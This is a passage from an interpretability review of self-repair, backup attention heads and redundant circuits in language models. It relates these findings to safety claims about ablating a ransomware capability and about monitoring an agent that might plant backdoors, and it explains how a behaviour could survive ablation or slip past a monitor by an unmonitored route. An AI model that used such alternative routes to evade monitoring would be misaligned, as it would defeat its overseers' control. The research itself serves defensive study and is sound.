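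Gong and colleagues then tested whether their method could find heads to make up for the backups missing from a circuit. They compared how much the circuit and the full model each lost when the name movers were removed. The two losses differed by 0.47 at first, by 0.24 after they added the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit, and by 0.30 when they added the documented backups instead. Eight random heads did not help. This test is much easier than the search that produced the gap of 3.09, because it involves only one set of ablated heads. It also doesn't reliably show whether a method has found the right heads, since the ranking from step 4 alone reduced the difference to 0.18 even though its top eight included only one documented backup.

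### Evidence from other models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the indirect object circuit in a larger GPT-2 model and found that what researchers had learned about particular heads also held for other tasks. But GPT-2 small remains the only model with a documented list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues had to test their method indirectly on other models.

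The researchers used induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, these heads predict B after the next A. In each of eight models, the researchers ablated the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by a ranking method. They measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated random tokens, then divided this by the damage from ablating the same four heads along with ten random ones. A value above 1 means the ten chosen heads mattered more than the random ones.

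| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random selection in every model, but in three of them both single ablation and taking the next induction heads did better. Averaged over model families, the best gradient-based method scored slightly higher than conditional co-ablation, at 6.86 against 6.70. Large damage is also ambiguous, because ablating a head that mattered all along can cause it too. These results are therefore weak evidence that the other models contain dormant backups like those in GPT-2 small.

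The researchers also tested the scores more directly by comparing them with each head's share of the repair, which they measured by freezing the head. Across four kinds of primary head, the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, so the score contains some information about repair beyond the name movers, but little about any given head.

### Whether "backup" is the right word

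Backup heads do more than fill in when name movers fail. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that on more general text the backup heads sometimes move names while the name movers are intact. Wang and colleagues had already found that most of the name movers and backups also help predict the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. The backups looked idle partly because researchers had studied them on one kind of sentence.

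The backup heads' outputs grow steadily as the name movers weaken, rather than switching on at a threshold. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers' outputs in stages, the backups' outputs grew by 4% with the name movers a quarter weaker, 8% with them at half strength and 15% with them removed.

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have responded to the ablation. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream in parallel, so nothing the name movers write can reach these two. Their outputs must have been the same before and after the ablation, and only the later layers' use of those outputs can have changed.

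For the heads that do respond, Rushing and Nanda propose that the residual stream carries a signal that a name needs moving. The earliest heads able to move the name act on this signal and mark it as handled, so later heads with the same ability do not act on it. If researchers ablate the early heads, the signal reaches the later heads unmarked, and they move the name instead. Rushing and Nanda supported this explanation by giving the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, after which the backups began to move names. They doubt that the explanation covers every kind of head. Induction heads, for instance, do not seem to have replacements, perhaps because the model depends on them for almost any text.

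If this is right, developers looking for alternative routes should examine what a model's parts do on other inputs, as well as what changes after an ablation. The company that edited its model to stop it writing ransomware could check which parts are active when the model writes legitimate encryption or backup software. Some of those parts may be able to perform the same function as the direction the company removed, even if they contributed little to ransomware before the edit.

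## Self-repair across language models

Researchers found the backup heads in GPT-2 small using one kind of sentence, and have since found self-repair in much larger models from several developers. They have also found that several mechanisms produce it, but only some give a model a second route to its answer.

### Direct and total effect

Researchers detect self-repair by measuring the effect of the same ablation in two ways. Let Y be the logit of the next token, z a component's normal output, and z′ the output that replaces it.

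Total effect = Y(z′) − Y(z)

Direct effect = Y(z′, everything downstream frozen at its normal output) − Y(z)

For the total effect, later components read the altered residual stream and may respond to it. For the direct effect they cannot respond, so the output loses only what the component itself contributed. The gap between the two is the rest of the network's response:

Self-repair = total effect − direct effect

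Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it with everything downstream frozen changes the logit by −0.5. Researchers usually drop the minus sign and say that the head has a direct effect of 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2 when later components are allowed to change, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers can calculate a component's direct effect on a token's logit without ablating anything. The model's final vector is the sum of its components' outputs, so they multiply one component's output by the token's row in the final matrix, keeping the model's last rescaling step fixed.

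The gap between the direct and total effects is a net figure, because an ablation can also remove information that later components use, which makes the total effect larger than the direct effect. If later components restore 0.3 but the missing information causes a further loss of 0.3, the gap is zero even though the network compensated.

### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer does less damage than its direct effect suggests, although one would expect it to do at least as much. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball". They applied resample ablation to one whole attention or MLP layer at a time and measured the logit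 of the token that the intact model ranked first.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top token's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

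McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in direct effect across all downstream layers. When they ablated middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that contributed 2 to the logit would thus lower it by about 0.6.

The size of the response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how well the line fits, not how much of the loss the network restored. Almost all of the response at that layer came from late MLP layers lowering the logit less, so the response isn't evidence of a backup.

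The experiment also tested the first explanation of backup heads, which was Wang and colleagues' suspicion that dropout produced them. The Chinchilla model showed self-repair although it was trained without dropout or any similar technique, so self-repair does not require dropout. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent itself occasionally breaks components during training, which would favour networks that can cope when components fail. Without some such benefit, self-repair is puzzling, since layers do not drop out when people use the model.

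### Single heads on ordinary text

Because removing a whole layer is drastic and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For Pythia-1B, for example, they used a million tokens from the model's training data. Since a head usually matters for only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest.

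Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. For the same head, it also varied widely between tokens, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction. Some heads in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that had no clear relation to how much ablating them hurt the model's predictions.

An average can therefore hide the cases that matter most for safety. A network that makes up for half of an ablation on average may make up for all of it on some inputs, and a removal claim has to hold for those inputs too.

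### Normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This was surprising because the model runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after those in the last layer. The cause was normalisation, the rescaling that the model applies to the final vector before computing the logits.

The model divides the vector by a factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Components that predict the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one of them usually shortens the vector. The new factor, S′, is then smaller than S, and dividing by it amplifies everything that remains:

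Change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head has a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so normalisation repairs 0.19 of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers, normalisation makes up for an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to get a meaningful average. The results also depend on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

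This kind of repair does not give the model another way to find the answer. Rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. Suppose a rival token in the example has a logit of 8, which the head does not affect, so the correct token initially leads by 2. That lead would fall to 1.5 without rescaling and falls to 1.53 with it, so rescaling restores only 0.03 of the 0.5 lost.

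### Erasure that stops when its target is gone

Erasure, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one's output, also produces self-repair. Copy suppression by attention heads is an example. If component P adds x to a logit and component N responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating P also removes N's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The measured self-repair is 0.7x, even though no other component has taken over P's function.

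MLP layers do this too, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of their erasure to a few neurons. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet when they ablated one head, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved change with the text. When they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A list compiled from a few prompts would therefore miss many of the neurons that compensate.

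Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of existing opposition. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge as true or false pairs of statements that differed only in the attribute asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

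Instead of deleting the core's signal, the researchers varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has its value for the opposite statement in the pair. At λ = 0 it lies halfway between the two and carries no information about the verdict. They measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct verdict at different strengths and fitted a straight line:

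E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the unit depends on that signal. A backup that switches on only after the signal is lost would not fit a line, because its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. Of the 68 slopes, 52 were negative, so those units counteracted the core.

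One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 at λ = 1 and about +1.1 at λ = −1, summed over the two statements in a pair. This change of sign need not be self-repair. The core supports the wrong verdict at λ = −1, so a neuron that always opposes the core supports the right one. A straight line between the two values gives about −0.5 at λ = 0, so without the core's signal this neuron would still slightly oppose the correct verdict.

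Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. In the "Mary" task, seven of the ten heads in GPT-2 small that their intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven opposed the name movers. This is still a narrow basis for a general theory. Their main experiment covers one task with a one-word answer. The response was smooth across the strengths they tested, but they tested too few to establish that it is exactly linear, and it levelled off beyond λ = −1.

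A safety claim could fail even if the theory is right. A unit with a negative γ and a positive "own" supports the behaviour once the core is gone, whether it has switched on or is merely no longer suppressed. The experiment also provides more direct evidence of other routes. In the three models checked separately for this, the average verdict on both true and false statements was still correct at λ = −1, although a monitor that read only the core neurons would have indicated the opposite.

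### Later heads that take up an unfinished task

Some repair does come from components that do the missing work. Rushing and Nanda explain the backup name movers as later heads performing a task that earlier heads have left undone. This explanation is part of a broader idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer's input is a guess at the final output and that the layer improves it. Several layers may then be able to perform the same task.

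Some evidence supports the hypothesis that a head stops when its task is done. The correct token's logit builds up gradually over many layers, and models remain fairly accurate without their last layer. Rushing and Nanda also added a head's own output to the residual stream that the head reads, which should make the head contribute less if the hypothesis is right. One head in GPT-2 medium did contribute less, in proportion to the amount added. Other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis does not obviously explain.

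The hypothesis also fits some heads poorly. Like induction heads, heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have replacements, although this is an informal observation. Other tasks need different steps in a fixed order. In the "Mary" task, the name movers use the signal from the S-inhibition heads, so a head after the name movers would act too late to replace the S-inhibition heads.

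Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in unablated models. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one added. In OLMo 7B, the pattern began to appear about a fifth of the way through training.

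The researchers then changed how much of a layer's output reached the next layer. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added output in the missing direction, especially early in the network. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer outputs several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this directly.

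GPT-2 and Phi were the two families without the pattern, and the researchers suggest that dropout may be the reason. If so, dropout is unnecessary for self-repair and may prevent one form of it.

### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how self-repair changes with a model's size. They used the "Mary" task and ablated the heads that retrieve the name. Their accounting splits the result exactly:

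Loss at the output = contribution removed − weaker copy suppression − backup response − normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers (the "backup response") contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed most of the rest.

The researchers then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted the ablation in each model to remove a similar contribution to the logit difference between the two names. In a further test, they froze the heads that responded most, except for the copy-suppression heads.

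| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Share repaired | Loss with backups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

A negative loss means that the correct name's lead grew. The three smaller models repaired more than they had lost, while the two largest repaired about a third of their loss. Much of the difference comes from copy suppression. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, copy-suppression heads lowered the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model, so the small model had much more suppression to lose.

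The larger models still have backups. Freezing the backups in the largest model raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. They are also spread across more heads. One head was enough to cover 90% of the heads' positive response in the model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 34 in the largest. Disabling the backups along with the main heads would therefore require finding many more of them.

Size alone does not determine how much a network repairs. The Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss at middle layers, more than twice the share in the Pythia model of similar size, although the task and ablations differed. Gupta and colleagues found less repair in larger models of the OPT family, but the models they measured were all far smaller than today's largest.

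### The off-distribution objection

An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. The model never encountered such states in training, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda take this objection seriously. They first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, then found that part of the effect was a by-product of normalisation. They suggest that other parts may be by-products too.

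Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions can easily produce unnatural states. If a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the origin. In real models, the researchers found that three common kinds of intervention shifted activations away from natural ones, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

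A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave dormant, because the model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it does not normally use. Grant and colleagues demonstrated this only in artificial examples, so it is unclear how often it happens in language models. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) offers a way to test detectors for the problem. It gives a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so researchers know which interventions produce a misleading result.

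Several findings suggest that self-repair is more than a reaction to unnatural states. The corrections between adjacent layers also occur in ordinary runs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block from a vision model with disturbances of the same size and location that are unrelated to the block's computation. The amount of compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

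Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but still running. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, a deliberately crude version of a method developers use to make models cheaper to run. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

How much the objection matters depends on the safety claim. The company that edited its ransomware model will publish the edited version, so users will run the ablated model. If the edit activates a pathway that was dormant in the original model, and the model uses it to write ransomware, the removal claim is false. The bank, however, monitors an intact model, so a pathway that runs only after an ablation is no threat to it. The bank needs to know whether some real input leads the agent to plant a backdoor without activating the feature.

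### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Corrupting the input avoids part of the objection, because every resulting activation comes from an actual input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers only on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, then tested whether they could predict the next number after some of the numbers were replaced. With 40% of the positions corrupted, a ten-layer model still gave the right answer about half the time.

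To find where the recovery happened, the researchers copied activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. In the first layer, this had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at intact ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more. They found a similar shift in pretrained language models tested on question answering. In the small model, ablating all eight heads of a single layer barely changed its average accuracy on corrupted sequences.

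This redundancy differs from that of backup heads because it lies in the input. A number sequence repeatedly reflects its rule, so the model can infer the rule from the numbers that remain. Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it. Their result still shows that a network can tolerate damage that its training never included. It also means that hiding one clue to a dangerous task, such as a keyword in a request, may not stop a model from inferring the task from the rest of the text.

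### From logits to features and behaviour

Most measurements of self-repair use a single token's logit on harmless text, so it is hard to tell from them whether a longer behaviour, such as writing a working program, would survive an ablation. Partial repair can be enough to fully preserve the model's choice of token. Suppose a token's logit is 3 higher than its nearest rival's, and one layer contributes 4 to that lead. Without repair, ablating the layer would put the rival ahead by 1. If the network makes up for 70% of the loss, the original token still leads by 1.8.

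Some searches for backups find none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models, removes each circuit, and repeats the search on what is left. The second search found no strong, compact replacement in any model, but it could have missed a backup spread over many connections or one that works only on other kinds of text.

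Repair measured at the logits also may not mean that features are repaired. A direct effect covers only what a component adds to the output, but a feature in the middle of a network may work almost entirely through later layers. When attention layer 20 compensated for layer 18 in the Chinchilla model, it might have recreated the features that layer 18 normally supplies, or only raised the same token's logit. McGrath and colleagues left open which happened and whether networks repair features at all.

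Answering that question would still not be enough for the company with the ransomware model. The company's edit prevents every component from writing along the direction r, so the network cannot restore the feature in its original form. The network could only repair it through other directions, and none of these experiments tested for that.

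## Several circuits for one behaviour

Self-repair becomes visible when researchers damage a network, but an intact network might also have several circuits running at once for the same behaviour. Researchers often find many circuits where they expected one. These may be different descriptions of one mechanism, each leaving out different parts, or they may be separate routes to the behaviour. They threaten a single-feature claim only if they are separate routes, because the behaviour can then survive when one of them fails.

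### Networks small enough to search completely

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that the researchers could list every possible circuit. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits computed XOR without error. They then tried to describe each of these 85 as a combination of logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit.

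Different descriptions of the same circuit do not add routes. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activity above 0.3 counts as "on" and an AND gate if the cutoff is 0.7, but it does the same thing in both cases. The 85 circuits are harder to judge, because two of them may run through different neurons or may differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the answer, and they count as two either way.

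The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, even though the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models use the same components for a vast number of tasks, so counts from toy networks may not carry over to them.

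Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters, since an explanation that lets people predict and control a model may be good enough. Uniqueness matters for a safety claim when people control one circuit but another can still produce the behaviour.

### Turning "Scar" into "Simba"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. The essay, from the interpretability company Goodfire, includes an experiment on Qwen3-32B. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. When the researchers removed 18 neurons related to the film, it answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was then 0.24, compared with 0.91 after they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

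The experiment shows that the 18 neurons matter as a group, but not whether a few of them would have been enough or whether other neurons could have had the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated both possibilities in three smaller models, using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar.

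For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activity at the last token with their activity when the model was given only the question's first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually flipped the model's preference from the final answer ("Scar") to the intermediate one ("Simba"). Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

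| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips a question | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Disjoint subsets, which have no neuron in common, were much more frequent when the model was less confident. They could flip the answer to 13 of 15 questions when the correct answer's logit led the intermediate answer's by less than 4, and to 4 of 13 when the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split means little.

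This pattern would arise if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose replacing any one of the 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2.8, replacing any six flips the answer, so the 12 neurons can be split into two halves, either of which is enough to flip it. If the lead is 4.2, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. Yavuz found that the effects did roughly add up, although replacing a subset usually had somewhat less effect than the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

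The implications of disjoint subsets for a safety claim depend on which answer represents the dangerous behaviour. If it is "Scar", the developers have two separate ways to stop it, and neither half of the group can maintain the answer when the other half changes. If it is "Simba", either of two separate sets of neurons can trigger it, so a monitor that reads one set could miss the other. The experiment shows only that altering either set can trigger "Simba", not that any real question would alter them in the same way.

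A behaviour that persists after researchers change a few neurons is more worrying for removal claims. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that models recall facts through several interpretable paths. Researchers usually had to change many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact, to make a model get it wrong. So even when a network's individual neurons are easy to interpret, there can be no single neuron whose removal erases the fact.

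### A control that random neurons do not provide

Researchers often test a chosen group of neurons by comparing it with a random group. Yavuz shows that a group can pass this test without carrying any information about the question. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to choose a country's capital from two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the correct option's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected group's effect also held for rephrased and new questions.

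Yavuz then gave the same 12 neurons the values they have on other capital questions. If they carried the information that the answer is Paris, values from a question about another country should have reduced the lead. The lead barely changed, because the neurons' activity was nearly the same on every question. A neuron's activity was typically 2.5, and it typically differed from the average over the other questions by only 0.12. The model depends on this nearly constant signal to answer well, but the signal does not seem to determine which city it chooses.

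The neurons from the two-step questions, by contrast, lowered the lead on other questions by a median of 9% to 18%, depending on the model, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question. A 100% reduction is enough to reach a tie. But copying in values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the lead by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

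The company with the ransomware model could use the same control by replacing the model's projection onto r with values from harmless coding requests. If the model still wrote ransomware, then r would carry something that all coding needs, not the plan for an attack.

### Circuits with few connections in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform the "Mary" task while sharing as few connections as possible. Their search learns an on-or-off switch for each of about 32,500 connections. It rewards circuits that are small, that solve the task with all other connections set to zero, and without which the rest of the model cannot solve it. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty on every connection already used.

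This produced two circuits, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all those in either circuit, and each chose the right name on every test prompt. Across 20 such searches, the circuits had about 930 connections each, but only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation.

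The paper's own removal test makes it doubtful that A and B are separate routes. Removing A left 93% of B's connections in place, yet the model chose the right name in only 46% of prompts, no better than guessing. Removing B had the same effect. If A and B were independent, either should have kept working without the other. Perhaps both depend on the 96 connections they share, or perhaps B works only when the other connections are inactive. In either case, removing A was enough to stop the behaviour.

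A circuit can also solve a task on its own by a method that the intact model does not use. Starting from the 11 shared connections, the researchers found a circuit of three that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of "Mary" in the intact model. In the three-connection circuit, nothing directs the head's attention, so it probably attends equally to every word and lowers the logit of each. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, this would lower "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead.

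In the full model, removing any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. One cut is enough to break the three-connection chain, so the full model can answer without the chain. The second cut must do damage in some other way, because at 31% accuracy the model favours the wrong name more often than the right one.

### Must such circuits exist?

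Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that faithful circuits with little overlap must exist. It makes three assumptions:

1. Each connection adds its own contribution to the residual stream, and removing the connection replaces that contribution with zero. The argument leaves out normalisation.
2. The effects of connections on the logits add up, apart from a small error.
3. The full model's top answer always leads by at least γ, and removing connections changes each logit by less than γ/2, so the top answer stays the same.

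The rest is counting. If a model has E connections, the number of circuits with s connections is

C(E, s) = E! / (s! (E − s)!)

Suppose no connection changes any measured logit by more than B. The total effect of a circuit on each logit then lies between −sB and sB. Divide that range into bins of width δ. If the researchers measure D logits in all, counting each prompt separately, the number of possible combinations of bins is at most about

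K = (2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ

If there are more circuits than combinations, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination, so their effects on every logit differ by at most δ. If there are so many more that the circuits in one combination can't all overlap heavily, two of them must also share few connections.

The claim that these circuits give the same answers as the full model comes from the third assumption. The count does not show this, because two circuits that fail in the same way also share a combination of bins.

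K also grows very quickly with the number of prompts. The proof divides the model coarsely. For GPT-2 small, this gives 12 × 13 = 156 removable connections, one for each head and MLP layer. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁵ ways to keep half of them. Even with ten bins per logit, this count guarantees a match on at most 45 measurements. The finer division used in the experiments raises this limit, but requiring low overlap lowers it.

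The second assumption also excludes dormant backups, because their effects are not additive. The argument gives a reason to expect searches to return different circuits when many small effects add up, but it doesn't show whether a given model has a second route to a given behaviour.

### Different circuits that work alike

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". Four versions of the task each used words of a different frequency, from rare to very common, and a fifth used a natural mixture. They extracted three circuits per version from each model, 75 in all.

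The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for the same version had on average only 38% of their combined connections in common. Circuits for different versions had slightly less, 37%. This could suggest that the model handles rare and common words by different routes, but several tests pointed the other way:

- Connections found for only one version improved performance on the other versions 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
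- In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five versions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.
- When the researchers copied activations from a sequence of rare words into a run on common words, or the reverse, the four larger models predicted the word that belonged to the copied activations at least 94% of the time.
- Removing a circuit lowered accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to less than half a percent for the other six.

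Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests correctly detected differences in both the circuits and their behaviour.

A single mechanism can have dispensable parts. Makou and colleagues think circuits vary because the search has to choose among connections that can replace one another. Almost all the connections specific to one version appeared in only one of the three extractions. The models thus seem to have many small alternative routes within a shared mechanism. Removing the shared part stops the behaviour, but blocking a single route may have no effect.

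### Consistency and specificity

A circuit found on one set of test prompts is useful for a safety claim only if the model also relies on it for other prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call this property consistency, and they call a circuit specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than on others. They measured both properties in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, the "Mary" task and school science questions.

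For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the 10% of components that mattered most by a gradient-based estimate. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. This circuit contained a median of 89% of the components selected for a single prompt when the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 4% when they were individual neurons.

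The results for specificity were the reverse, with circuits of neurons more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy on that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The difference was far larger for circuits of neurons. The circuit found also depended on the search method. Two methods looking for the same task's circuit of heads and layers agreed on only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks overlapped by 56%.

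These results make it harder to show that a dangerous behaviour has been removed. If the behaviour stops after developers ablate whole heads and layers, they may have disabled something that every task needs, which they can check by testing unrelated tasks. Ablating neurons does more specific damage, but the neurons that matter for one request may hardly matter for the next. Low overlap between the top 10% of neurons for different prompts does not by itself show that the model uses different routes, because the top 10% can change when many neurons have similar scores.

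### Telling descriptions from routes

Evidence that two circuits each work in isolation is not enough to show that they are separate routes, as circuits A and B in GPT-2 small illustrate. Experiments on the full model are more informative.

| Experiment | Several descriptions of one mechanism | Several routes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one circuit and leave the rest of the model running | The behaviour stops | The behaviour continues, unless the routes share a part that the removal disables |
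| Add the connections found for one kind of input to the shared ones | Performance improves on all kinds of input | Performance improves mainly on that kind |
| Copy activations between kinds of input | The answer follows the copied activations | The copied activations may not work |

The second and third experiments can detect routes that handle different inputs, but not parallel routes that run on the same input and are joined by an OR gate. Detecting those requires removing components. If the behaviour continues after removal, freezing the remaining components shows whether a parallel route or a dormant backup is producing it.

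If several routes share a bottleneck, the company with the ransomware model can block them all with one edit there. The bank's monitor is safe only if the direction it reads lies on such a bottleneck. Suppose the agent can write one kind of backdoor through the monitored direction and another kind without it. Ablating the direction on examples of the first kind would stop the behaviour completely, but the engineers would learn nothing about the second kind.

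A search can also miss alternative circuits in the "Mary" task. When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded the three connections through head 10.7 from their search, they found no circuit that solved the whole task with more than 80% accuracy. But when they split the prompts by which name comes first, they found small circuits that worked well for each order without those connections. The company could similarly miss an alternative route if it looked for one replacement circuit covering all ransomware requests. It would have to search separately for each kind of request, such as ransomware for Windows and for Linux.

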